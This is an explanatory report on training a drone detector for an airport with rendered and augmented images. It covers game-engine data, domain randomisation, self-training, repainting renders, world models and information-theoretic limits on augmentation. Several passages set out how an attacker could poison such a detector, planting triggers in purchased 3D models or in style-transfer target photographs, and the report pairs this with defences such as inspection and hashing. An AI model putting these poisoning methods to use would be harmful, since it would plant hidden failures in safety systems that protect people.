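Richter and colleagues labelled their frames from GTA V in 49 hours, about 7 seconds each. They estimate that the methods used for earlier datasets would have taken one person at least 12 years. They then trained a model to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The usual score for this task is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that are in the class according to both the model and the correct labels by the number that are in it according to at least one of them, then averages over the classes.

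On CamVid, a set of real street scenes with 367 training pictures, a model trained only on the real pictures scored 65.0%. A model trained only on 24,966 frames from the game scored 43.6%, so the frames could not replace the real pictures entirely. Adding the frames to all the real pictures raised the score to 68.9%. Adding them to a third of the real pictures gave 65.2%, so they made up for the removal of about 245 real pictures.

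The game's images also raised the score on KITTI, from 59.0% to 61.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0% to 29.7%. The changes in the other ten classes roughly cancelled out, and the score for cyclists fell. The real training set had only 100 pictures, so it may have shown too few pedestrians. This is encouraging for an airport that lacks pictures of drones, although the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 46 test pictures.

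Johnson-Roberson and colleagues asked whether rendered pictures could replace real ones altogether. They trained car detectors on frames from GTA V or on Cityscapes, and tested them on 7,481 real photographs from KITTI. The average precision depended on how small or hidden the cars were:

| Training pictures | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from GTA V | 0.554 | 0.383 | 0.290 |
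| 50,000 from GTA V | 0.686 | 0.501 | 0.393 |
| 200,000 from GTA V | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.421 |
| 2,975 from Cityscapes | 0.625 | 0.427 | 0.357 |

Both of the larger rendered sets gave better training results than the real set in every category, but 10,000 rendered pictures gave worse results than fewer than 3,000 real ones. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues accept that a rendered picture seems to be less useful for training than a real one, because light, colour and texture vary less in the game. The game's pictures may also be repetitive, since the researchers could save the same moment in up to five kinds of weather. Increasing the rendered set from 50,000 pictures to 200,000 improved results only slightly for the harder cars and not at all for the easy ones.

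Even the detectors trained on rendered images had used some real data, because every detector started from a network already trained on ImageNet's photographs. The boxes in Cityscapes came from rough outlines, which may have lowered its detector's score in a test that required a 70% overlap with the correct box. The game images also had about as many cars per picture as KITTI. Cityscapes had the advantage of coming from Germany, like KITTI, and showing similar cars and roads in daylight.

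Later results are also mixed. *GCISG* (2022) trained detectors on the same 10,000 game pictures and tested them on Cityscapes, requiring only 50% overlap between predicted and true boxes. An ordinary detector scored 45.1%, and a training method designed for rendered data raised this to 54.6%. *Semantic-Aware Domain Generalized Segmentation* (2022) tested models that label every pixel. A standard model trained on GTA V scored 73.95% on new pictures from the game but 29.32% on Cityscapes. The paper's own method raised the Cityscapes score to 39.75%.

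Bad weather and darkness widen the gap. ISW, an earlier method for the same problem, scored 36.58% on Cityscapes in that study. In tests reported in *Exploring Semantic Consistency and Style Diversity for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2024), it scored about 33% in rain and in fog, 30% in snow and only 6% at night, although the game also includes night scenes. Researchers still use the move from GTA V to real streets as a standard test, as in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026). *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (2026) states that models trained only on renders with randomly varied scenes typically do worse on real pictures.

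The airport's alternative to rendered data is probably photographs from other airports, and rendered data compares more favorably with those. Liu and colleagues' detector trained on ray-traced images from ISETAuto scored 0.62 on KITTI, while detectors trained on two sets of real photographs from elsewhere scored 0.67 and 0.65. *Play and Learn* (2016), an early study of game images, found that networks trained on real data did better on average when tested on another real dataset, but that a network trained on a game was competitive on pedestrians, cars and trees.

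### Whether the characteristics exist only in one engine

NCSC's 2022 wording implies that an engine's oddities appear in no other engine's images. If renders from different engines had most of their oddities in common, a model trained on one engine should do better on another engine's pictures than on photographs. *Semantic-Aware Domain Generalized Segmentation* makes it possible to check this, because it also used SYNTHIA, a virtual city built in Unity. These are the mIoU scores of its standard model:

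| Trained on | Tested on GTA V | Tested on SYNTHIA | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA V | 73.95% | 26.19% | 29.32% |
| SYNTHIA | 26.34% | 70.84% | 23.18% |
| Cityscapes (real) | 42.58% | 24.32% | 77.93% |

The model trained on GTA V images did slightly worse on SYNTHIA images than on photographs of real streets. The model trained on photographs did much better on GTA V images than the model trained on SYNTHIA did.

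Liu and colleagues found much the same with car detectors. On ray-traced pictures from ISETAuto, a detector trained on SYNTHIA scored 0.27, and one trained on Synscapes, which is also ray-traced, scored 0.31. One trained on varied real photographs from the Berkeley Deep Drive collection scored 0.60. For this purpose, therefore, the ISETAuto pictures had less in common with the other ray-traced set than with real photographs.

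These results support NCSC's warning, but they don't isolate the engine's effect. SYNTHIA and GTA V also differ in their streets, vehicles and camera positions. A proper test would render the same scenes with the same 3D models in two engines, which neither study did.

The 2022 wording is also too narrow, because some characteristics, such as missing sensor noise and reused meshes, can occur in any engine. It is too broad as well, because other characteristics depend on settings within a single engine. When Liu and colleagues changed only the curve that converts light into pixel values, detectors trained on images made with one curve often did badly on images made with another. NCSC's vaguer 2024 wording fits this evidence better. Mixing images from different engines would dilute only the characteristics that the engines don't share.

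### What an attacker could do with the engine or its 3D models

An attacker may be able to use the same engine as the airport. The NCSC warns that attackers can also get anything a developer gets from a public source. It describes how an attacker can use a stand-in model that resembles the target to prepare an attack. The attack is more likely to work on the target if both models started from the same public model.

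The same could be true of two models trained on renders from the same engine, although this is an inference, not a demonstrated attack. The attacker would render drones, train a detector on them and find out which features it relies on. If it relies on clean, sharp edges, the attacker could try covering a real drone's edges with something ragged. The attacker could also do this with public photographs, but an engine lets them change one detail at a time and make as many images as they need.

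Outsiders can study an engine's regularities. Richter and colleagues had no access to GTA V's source code, so they intercepted the instructions the game sent to the graphics hardware. While an annotator worked, their software found 2,295 rules linking a mesh, texture or shader to a kind of object. They did this to save labelling time, but an attacker could look for similar rules. The interception also worked on three engines used in major commercial games.

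An attacker could also plant a trigger through purchased 3D models, which have their own supply chain. NCSC tells developers to obtain digital assets from trusted suppliers, though its examples are software and trained models. Poisoning a 3D model could take much less work than poisoning photographs, where an attacker has to alter 1,000 files to plant a trigger in 1,000 images. If one of the airport's 20 drone meshes has a trigger painted on it, and the airport uses each mesh equally often, the engine will automatically put the trigger into 1,000 of the 20,000 pictures.

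Accurate labels don't prevent this. Suppose the airport also buys models of birds, so that the detector can learn to tell them from drones, and the supplier has put a small yellow patch on each one. The engine correctly labels them all as birds, but the detector may still learn that a yellow patch means a bird, and then ignore a drone with a yellow sticker. Buying every bird from one supplier would be especially risky, because the whole class would carry the patch. Lu and colleagues showed that such an attack can work with correctly labelled pictures, but nobody appears to have tested it with 3D models.

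Plugins also need checking, because they are programs and can do more damage than an image. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues relied on two plugins from outside developers to extract their data from GTA V.

The airport has one advantage over a developer who downloads photographs, because a person can examine 50 models from every side much more easily than 20,000 pictures. The airport could also keep a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) of every mesh and texture, and record which pictures used it. If a supplier later proved untrustworthy, the airport could find and remove every affected picture. Richter and colleagues used hashes to recognise the same resource across sessions of the game. Their hashes were not cryptographic, which was fine for labelling, but the airport would need cryptographic ones, because an attacker might otherwise be able to make a harmful file with the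 same hash as a harmless one.

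## Ways to make rendered data work on real scenes

The airport could try to fix its engine's faults one at a time, by buying more drone models, improving the light and adding sensor noise, but that is expensive and would never catch every fault. Most developers instead leave the engine as it is and use one of four cheaper methods to try to stop the detector from depending on the engine's oddities. A more recent alternative is to replace the engine with a generative model.

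### Randomising textures, lights and cameras

Domain randomisation changes the textures, lights and camera at random from one picture to the next, often in absurd ways, so that no particular look goes with any label. The simple detector from the previous section shows why this works, because its first training step depends only on the average of each feature multiplied by the error. Let $e$ be +1 if a picture has sharp edges and −1 if it has soft ones, and let $y$ be +1 if it shows a drone and −1 if it doesn't. The error starts out proportional to $y$. If the developer tosses a coin to choose the edges, then

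$$\mathbb{E}[e\,y] = \mathbb{E}[e]\,\mathbb{E}[y] = 0,$$

and the weight on sharp edges stays at zero.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states that training encourages a network to ignore a randomised property if the label is independent of it. Randomising the wrong property therefore does harm. For example, if the airport covers its birds in random textures, the detector will learn to ignore feathers, which would have helped it on real photographs.

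In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks on rendered pictures to locate a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. They covered every surface in random colours, gradients or checks, varied the lights, moved the camera by a few centimetres and added up to ten other objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam pictures of a real table, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on rendered pictures. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

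The networks worked well only on the kinds of variation included in their training. When Tobin and colleagues left the extra objects out of the training scenes, the error on real pictures with extra objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. On real pictures without them, it rose only from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm, so testing on such pictures alone would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy also fell sharply when the training scenes used fewer than 1,000 textures.

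Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied the method to cars. They wrapped 36 car models in random photographs and placed them among floating cones and spheres, in front of unrelated backgrounds. They compared 100,000 of these pictures with Virtual KITTI, a set of 2,500 rendered pictures designed to look as much like KITTI's real streets as possible. These are the average precision scores, as percentages, of three types of detector on 500 real photographs from KITTI:

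| Detector | Trained on randomised pictures | Trained on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |

The best of the three detectors did about as well when trained on images that looked nothing like a street as when trained on careful imitations of one, and the other two did better with the unrealistic images. Tremblay and colleagues stopped training when the score on the test photographs stopped improving, so all six scores, two for each detector, are probably a little too high. Random lighting mattered most, and in a separate series of tests, fixing the lights reduced the score from 73.7 to 67.6.

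When set to find nearly every car, detectors trained on the randomised pictures gave more false alarms than those trained on Virtual KITTI. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that the cause was missing context, since real cars often park in rows and the rendered ones were scattered at random. The survey *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) describes structured domain randomisation as the next logical step. This method keeps the variation but arranges objects more plausibly.

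Too much variation also causes problems. *A general approach to bridge the reality-gap* (2020) objects that the network has to learn to cope with all the arbitrary changes as well as its actual task, which takes longer and may be harder than necessary. Too little variation leaves real scenes outside the range. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first to make the random range include it, so even this method needs some real measurements.

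Randomisation could also block one of the attacks on purchased 3D models. If a supplier has painted a yellow patch on every bird, random textures will cover it, but they won't remove a trigger built into the mesh, such as an extra fin.

### Adding a small set of real photographs

In fine-tuning, a developer trains a detector on renders, then continues training it on real photographs with smaller adjustments. Tremblay and colleagues did this with randomised renders and 6,000 labelled KITTI photographs. A detector trained only on the photographs scored 96.4 out of 100. Training on the renders first raised the score to 98.5, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half.

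But an airport with only 200 photographs of drones is far short of 6,000, and photographs from elsewhere may not help much. A detector trained on COCO, a large general collection of photographs that includes cars, scored 56.1 on KITTI. Further training on randomised renders raised the score to 83.7.

The airport could also mix photographs and renders from the start of training, which helped when Richter and colleagues added game frames to real street scenes in 2016. If it keeps 50 photographs for testing and mixes the other 150 with 20,000 renders, fewer than 1% of the training pictures will be real. A common solution is to draw half of every training batch from the photographs. But each photograph then appears 133 times as often as each render, so a poisoned or mislabelled photograph also gets 133 times the influence of a bad render.

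Fine-tuning has a similar weakness because the detector trains on the photographs after the rendered images. If nearly all the photographs show clear skies, the detector may lose some of what it learned from rendered fog. The airport would notice this only if it had kept some photographs of foggy scenes for testing.

### Learning from photographs without labels

Unlabelled photographs are much easier to get, and the airport's own camera takes thousands. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled renders and unlabelled photographs together. The most common approach is self-training, which Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use to label every pixel of a street scene. It needs two copies of a network, a teacher and a student:

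1. The student trains on renders, using the engine's labels.
2. The teacher predicts a label for each pixel of a real photograph. The training program keeps the predictions in which the teacher's confidence is above a threshold, such as 96.8%.
3. The student trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.
4. The program moves the teacher's parameters 1% of the way towards the student's, and the cycle starts again.

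Suppose the teacher recognises real drones only when they are close. The student learns from these examples how real drones look through the airport's camera, and can then recognise some that are further away. The teacher gradually learns to do the same, so its next pseudo-labels include drones at greater distances.

The same loop can reinforce mistakes. If the teacher confidently labels distant drones as birds, the student learns the error and passes it back, which Cheon and colleagues call confirmation bias. A high confidence threshold prevents some of these errors, but it also excludes the difficult pixels that the student most needs to learn. Cheon and colleagues use SAM, a model that finds the outlines of objects, to extend confident labels to whole objects. Their method scored 1.3 points higher than a strong earlier method.

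Researchers usually measure progress by adapting a model from Grand Theft Auto V to Cityscapes. The model trains on the 24,966 labelled game frames and 2,975 unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. As *CoPT* (2025) describes, the test covers 19 classes in 500 other Cityscapes photographs. The score is again mean intersection over union (mIoU). Suppose 100 pixels show a pedestrian and the model marks 80 pixels, 60 of them correctly. The union is 120 pixels, so the score for pedestrians is 60/120, or 50%. Every class counts equally in the average, however few pixels it has.

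| Training data | Model | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Game frames only | An older network | 37.1% |
| Game frames only | SegFormer, a newer network | 47.2% |
| Game frames and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs | VFM-UDA++ | 79.8% |
| Three rendered datasets and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs | VFM-UDA++ | 81.5% |
| Labelled photographs from other real datasets | VFM-UDA++ network | 83.0% |
| Labelled Cityscapes photographs | VFM-UDA++ network | 85.0% |

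The first score comes from *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026), which also lists adaptation methods from 2018 and 2019 that scored between 42.4% and 46.5%. The second comes from *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (Kalšan, Zavadski and colleagues, 2025). *VFM-UDA++* (2025) reports the other four, and its 79.8% is among the highest published scores for this test.

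Adapted renders are now within about 5 points of real labels, but adaptation accounts for only part of the rise from 37.1%. The best model also uses a much stronger network, pretrained on a huge collection of images. Changing the network alone raised the score without adaptation by 10 points. *ICM* (2026) also found that a newer pretrained network, DINOv3, greatly improved an existing adaptation method in a test that moved from clear to bad weather.

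An average over 19 classes can also hide near-total failure on one of them. The older network averaged 37.1% but scored 0.1% on trains. One early adaptation method raised the score for roads from 53.8% to 92.3%, but the score for trains only to 2.2%. An airport that cares about a single rare object should check the score for that object.

### Repainting renders to look real

Kalšan and colleagues criticise self-training because it changes the model without producing any pictures that a person could inspect. Style transfer produces such pictures by using a network to repaint each render in the style of a set of real photographs. The developer then trains the detector on the repainted renders.

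In *Enhancing photorealism enhancement*, Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) altered frames from Grand Theft Auto V to look like Cityscapes. Their network received each frame along with the engine's stored values for shape, material and light. Training penalised changes to the structure of the picture and rewarded pictures that a discriminator classified as real photographs. The network made car paint glossier, smoothed the roads and turned parched hills green. The Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ, fell from 41.4 to 11.0. People who compared pairs of pictures also found the results more realistic than those of nine other methods.

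Earlier methods often painted trees in the sky. Richter and colleagues attribute this to differences in content between the two datasets. The top of a game frame usually shows sky, while the top of a Cityscapes photograph often shows trees. (*Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) describes the game's cities as American in style, whereas Cityscapes shows Germany and its neighbours.) A discriminator can therefore recognise many real photographs by the trees at the top, and the generator gets a better score by adding some. Similarly, several methods painted a star logo at the bottom of the picture, because the car that carried the Cityscapes camera had one on its bonnet.

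Richter and colleagues solved this by showing the discriminator small patches, each about 7% of a picture, and comparing patches with similar content, such as road with road. The generator then gained little from adding trees. The Kernel Inception Distance doesn't reliably detect this fault, because a network that returned a real Cityscapes photograph regardless of the render would get an excellent score. They therefore also measured realism on matching patches, and their method again did better than the others.

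### How repainting can add or remove a tumour

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed how far such a change of content can go. They trained eleven versions of CycleGAN, a popular style transfer method, to turn one type of brain scan into another. Half of the original scans showed a tumour. In the target set, the scans CycleGAN had to imitate, the share with tumours ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions.

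CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when no scan in the target set had one, and added tumours to healthy brains when every target scan did. As the share of target scans with tumours rose between these extremes, a separate classifier diagnosed tumours in a larger share of the translated scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate and the scans came from a simulated dataset, but the trend was clear, and the changes are visible in the published pictures.

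The training objective rewards this behaviour. Let $s$ be the share of original pictures that contain an object and $t$ its share in the target set. If the network erases the object from a fraction $r$ of the pictures that have it, and adds it to a fraction $q$ of those that don't, its output matches the target only when

$$s(1-r) + (1-s)q = t.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $t = 0$, the network has to erase every tumour. For the airport, suppose half the renders show a drone and the target set is the airport's archive, where one photograph in 500 shows one. A perfect match with the fewest changes would erase the drone from 99.6% of the renders that had one. Those renders would keep the engine's "drone" labels, so the detector would train on thousands of pictures of empty sky labelled "drone".

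CycleGAN is meant to prevent this by requiring that a second network can turn the translated picture back into the original. But the first network can hide the information needed for this in the translated picture, so the tumour can disappear and still reappear in the reconstruction. In the same study, the method that changed the least content compared each output with the correct scan, pixel by pixel. The airport can't do that because it has no real photograph of each rendered scene. It could instead match the contents of the rendered and real sets, by repainting renders that contain drones in the style of real photographs that also contain them, or compare small patches as Richter and colleagues did.

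Cohen and colleagues warned doctors against diagnosing patients from translated scans, but did not discourage developers from training on them. Such training data still needs correct labels. Kalšan and colleagues used a diffusion model to paint new street scenes from the label maps of rendered datasets, then trained SegFormer on them. The model sometimes drew a train where the label map had a bus. Training on the original labels instead of pseudo-labels reduced the score on Cityscapes from 72.8% to 59.2% for one dataset and from 72.9% to 66.4% for another. Part of the drop came from differences in how datasets define classes. For example, one counts a pickup as a car and another counts it as a truck. Whether the mismatch came from the diffusion model or the class definitions, the developer no longer had the exact labels that made the rendering engine attractive.

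Repainting still helps. Kalšan and colleagues trained SegFormer on game frames, and it scored 47.2% with the original frames, 64.6% with frames repainted by a reduced version of Richter and colleagues' 2021 method, 67.9% with CycleGAN and 70.8% with their own method. All the repainted sets used pseudo-labels from a model already adapted to Cityscapes, so some of the gain probably came from the labels. Their method also raised the score for VEIS, a crude dataset that one person made in a day, from 34.5% to 74.4%. An airport that plans to repaint its renders may therefore not need expensive 3D models.

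The same method did much worse in fog, rain, snow and darkness, reaching only about 50% on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in those conditions. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) also combines both kinds of generator. It first makes a game image more realistic with a diffusion model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, then matches the result to a particular set of real photographs.

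Style transfer can also reintroduce poisoning. If an attacker has put a small pattern on half the photographs in the target set, the objective rewards a network for adding that pattern to half the renders. Although the detector is never trained on the target photographs, the airport should choose them as carefully as its training photographs.

### Simulators that learn from video

A learned world simulator, or world model, generates the scene itself by predicting what a camera would show next, given what has happened so far and what the user does. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces realistic 3D environments that a user can move around in. According to the news report *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, it can retain an object's appearance after the user looks away, while earlier world models lost it almost immediately. NVIDIA's Cosmos models serve a similar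 purpose for robots and vehicles.

The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3 and announced it on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or replay a recorded drive with a different route. The model generates camera pictures and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road, which its cars could not easily record in large numbers.

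A model like this avoids several faults of game engines. It doesn't reuse a small set of meshes or calculate light with a simplified formula, and it can learn sensor noise and lens blur from real footage. It also doesn't need an artist to build each scene.

In exchange, the developer takes on the risks of a generative model. The model is trained to match the distribution of its training videos, so it may draw common events well and rare ones badly, and some settings may make it favour typical scenes. It could also reproduce private footage or pass on the effects of poisoned videos. The airport can inspect purchased meshes and trace their use, but it can't do the same with millions of videos mixed together in a network's parameters. If one video is poisoned, the airport can't easily tell which generated pictures it affected. A world model also has no exact record of which pixels belong to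 a drone, unless the developer adds another source of labels.

Rare events are the main reason to use a world model, and simulations of them are the hardest to check. Waymo says Genie 3's knowledge lets the company explore situations its cars never observed. If no Waymo car has recorded an elephant with lidar, Waymo has no recording of its own to compare with the generated one. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also plans to test its driving system in these simulations, but such tests measure performance in the generated world, just as tests on rendered data measure performance on renders.

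Quality also becomes harder to keep stable as a simulated scene gets longer. Waymo reports that a more efficient version of its model can produce longer scenes, but it gives no figures for how accurate they remain.

Waymo gets its most realistic and factual simulations by converting video from an ordinary camera, because the video shows a real scene. An airport could start from its own footage of the runway in snow and have the model add only the drone. The snow, the runway and the camera's noise would then be real, and a person would only have to check the drone and its label.

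## Whether augmentation can add information

The NCSC's third limit is that augmentation can only manipulate the original dataset. If the airport flips, crops and darkens its 200 photographs until it has 20,000, every picture still comes from one of the original 200. A theorem called the data processing inequality states this limit exactly. The theorem is correct, but most real augmentation breaks at least one of its premises, and its measure of information assumes a learner with unlimited computing power.

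### The argument and its premises

Let $\theta$ be a fact about the world that the airport doesn't know, such as how drones look in falling snow. Let $D$ be the original dataset and $A$ the new examples. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The fact $\theta$ influences what is in $D$.
2. A program computes $A$ from $D$ and from random numbers that have nothing to do with $\theta$.
3. Therefore $A$ contains no more information about $\theta$ than $D$ does, and someone with both $D$ and $A$ knows no more about $\theta$ than someone with $D$ alone.

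"Information" here means mutual information. The entropy $H(\theta)$ measures how uncertain someone is about $\theta$, in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities is one bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the data reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(\theta;D) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D).$$

The proof takes two steps. Suppose someone already has $D$. The program knew nothing about $\theta$ except what was in $D$, so once $D$ is fixed, the chance that it produces a particular $A$ is the same whatever $\theta$ is. In symbols, $P(A \mid D,\theta) = P(A \mid D)$. Bayes' rule then gives

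$$P(\theta \mid D,A) = P(\theta \mid D)\,\frac{P(A \mid D,\theta)}{P(A \mid D)} = P(\theta \mid D).$$

Seeing $A$ as well as $D$ therefore changes nobody's beliefs about $\theta$, which means that $I(\theta;D,A) = I(\theta;D)$. For the second step, suppose the person throws $D$ away and keeps only $A$. Losing data can't reduce uncertainty on average, so

$$I(\theta;A) \le I(\theta;D,A) = I(\theta;D).$$

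A GAN trained only on $D$ also meets the premises, because its only inputs are $D$ and random numbers. The conclusion therefore holds whatever the training objective. Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020) proved this in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, written for physicists who hoped that GANs could make up for a shortage of simulated particle collisions. Their proof covers rare events as well as common ones, and it applies even to a GAN trained without faults, so better training would not change the result.

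Matchev and colleagues compare the problem to sharpening a grainy CCTV picture. If the picture fits two people equally well, software can still produce a clear face, but a different program could just as easily produce the other person's. Likewise, a generator trained on the airport's archive, which contains no snow, might produce something that looks like snow, but no real snow would have influenced the result.

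### Ten coin tosses and a thousand copies

Someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. The estimated chance of heads is 0.7, and its standard error, the typical size of the mistake, is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/10}$, or about 0.145. A program then draws from the ten results at random 1,000 times, putting each result back after drawing it, and produces a list with about 700 heads. If an analyst treats the list as 1,000 new tosses, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.0145. The estimate then appears ten times as precise, although it still rests on only ten tosses.

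The error in the odds is much larger than a factor of ten. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and both were equally likely at the start. Seven heads in ten tosses make the odds about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the biased coin, which is weak evidence. Treating the copies as real tosses raises that figure to the hundredth power, giving odds of more than $10^{35}$ to 1.

Now suppose the coin is fair. Ten tosses split unevenly about 75% of the time, and the copying makes nearly every uneven split look like proof of bias. A statistical test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 77% of the time.

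Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, likewise prove that examples drawn from any distribution built only from the original sample add exactly zero Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. For the coin, the Fisher information is $10/(0.7 \times 0.3)$, about 48, and one over its square root is the standard error of 0.145. The analyst who counts the copies as tosses wrongly adds about 4,760 to that 48.

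People make the same mistake with generated records. In a simulation study, *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023), Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues found that treating synthetic records as real ones led to far too many false positives, even when the estimates were unbiased. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, warns that doing so can also bias the estimates.

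*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a correction for simple generators. An analyst with $m$ synthetic records made from $n$ real ones multiplies the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1+m/n}$. For the coin, this is $0.0145 \times \sqrt{101}$, or about 0.146, which is slightly above the original 0.145 because the copying adds a little noise. Decruyenaere and colleagues found that the correction was not enough for deep generative models, whose errors shrink more slowly with more real data.

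The airport could easily make the coin mistake when it tests its detector. If it made 100 altered copies of each of its 50 test photographs, the margin of error would appear to fall from about 8 percentage points to 0.8, but the airport would still have tested the detector on only 50 real scenes.

Training is a different matter, and Dale and colleagues explicitly exclude prediction from their argument. A detector trained on flipped and darkened photographs may well perform better than one trained on the originals. That would be consistent with the theorem, but the source of the improvement would still need explaining.

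### Knowledge that comes with a transformation

Flipping a photograph of a drone to augment a dataset requires someone to know that the mirror image of a drone is still a drone, whereas copying a list of coin tosses requires no knowledge of coins. The developer's knowledge comes from the world and not from $D$, so the second premise does not hold.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the inequality to cover outside help. If $S$ is any signal from outside the dataset, then

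$$I(\theta;A) \le I(\theta;D,S) = I(\theta;D) + I(\theta;S \mid D).$$

The last term is the information about $\theta$ that $S$ provides and $D$ does not. Li and colleagues call a process information-open when this term is above zero, and information-closed when it has no such signal. They were considering language models and signals such as automatic checks on a model's answers, but the algebra also applies to a developer who decides which way to flip a photograph.

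Suppose 190 of the airport's drones are flying from left to right. Nothing in the photographs rules out direction as part of what makes something a drone. The developer knows it isn't, and can teach the detector this by flipping the pictures. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating photographs so that a model doesn't associate "sky" or "ocean" with a particular part of the picture. They see augmentation as a way for developers to express beliefs they would otherwise have to build into the model's design. If the airport used a network that always gave a picture and its mirror image the same score, the flipped photographs would teach it nothing new.

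Dale and colleagues also give a coin example in which augmentation is the right choice. An analyst knows that a faulty recorder drops every second head. If the record shows seven heads and three tails, the coin probably landed heads about 14 times, so adding seven heads improves the estimate from 0.7 to about 0.82. The seven extra heads are copies, like the thousand in the earlier list, but here the analyst's knowledge of the recorder justifies adding them.

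If the developer's belief is wrong, the model learns the mistake from the new pictures. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of each handwritten digit and turns a random half of the pictures upside down without changing their labels. Half the pictures that look like a 9 will have the label "6", so even a perfect learner can only guess between the two. It will misread about half of all 6s and 9s, so its accuracy on upright digits can't exceed 90%.

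Whether a transformation is safe also depends on what the detector has to do. Aircraft carry a red light on the left wing and a green one on the right, and some drones copy this arrangement. An observer facing an approaching aircraft sees the red light on the right, but a mirror image puts it on the left, as if the aircraft were flying away. Flipping images horizontally is therefore harmless if the detector only has to find drones, but harmful if it also has to report which ones are approaching at night.

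*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a legal angle. In its hypothetical example, Amazon corrects a biased hiring algorithm by adding synthetic women's résumés. Whoever writes them has to assume something about how women's real résumés differ from men's, and people could reasonably dispute that assumption. Augmented data can therefore represent the world either better or worse than the data it came from.

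### Assumptions built into a generator

*GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) argues that generative networks add statistical precision beyond that of the training sample. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describes a test of this kind, in which a GAN trained on 100 events produced events that were together worth somewhat less than 300 real ones. Returns diminished quickly. The first 100 generated events were worth as much as the training data, but the next 900 were worth only about 100 more real events.

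The gain comes from assuming that the distribution is smooth, so it does not contradict the theorem. With so few events, a plain count is full of accidental gaps and clumps. A network tends to learn a smooth distribution, which fills the gaps, and in this test the true distribution was smooth. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* compares this to fitting a curve, where the choice of curve also adds information. Fitting a function to the same 100 events made them as informative as about 500, a larger gain than the GAN gave.

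In the theorem of Matchev and colleagues, the analyst may use any method on the original data. An analyst who fits a smooth curve directly to the 100 events gets the benefit of smoothness without a GAN. The GAN seems to add information only when its results are compared with those of an analyst limited to counting events.

*An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) finds that amplifying a dataset leaves its information content unchanged and trades resolution for more events. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of a molecular simulation. Adding the model's output gave estimates about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation. Past a certain point, more synthetic data stopped helping, and they attribute this limit to the training data and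 the model together.

Smoothing suits molecular fluctuations, but it suits an airport's archive less well because a single odd photograph there may be important. A generator that smooths over accidental clumps in the data could smooth over that photograph too.

### Pretrained generators and other people's data

Most developers who want generated pictures today fine-tune an existing generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on their own photographs instead of training one from scratch. That generator has already learned from an enormous collection $D'$ of pictures from the web, many presumably showing snow and some showing drones. The limit on what the new pictures can contain is therefore $I(\theta;D,D')$, which may be much larger than $I(\theta;D)$.

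The inequality still applies to the larger collection. A generator can't contain more information about drones in snow than $D$ and $D'$ do together, and it has probably lost much of $D'$ in training. So in principle the airport would do at least as well by finding the relevant web pictures and training on those. Only experiments can show whether it would do better in practice.

Outside data also makes double counting harder to notice. Dale and colleagues describe a hospital that adds synthetic patients from a shared repository to its own records. If the repository built those patients partly from the hospital's records, some of the information they seem to add is already in the hospital's data. The hospital can't calculate how confident to be without knowing how many real patients were used to make the synthetic ones and how many of those are also in its own records.

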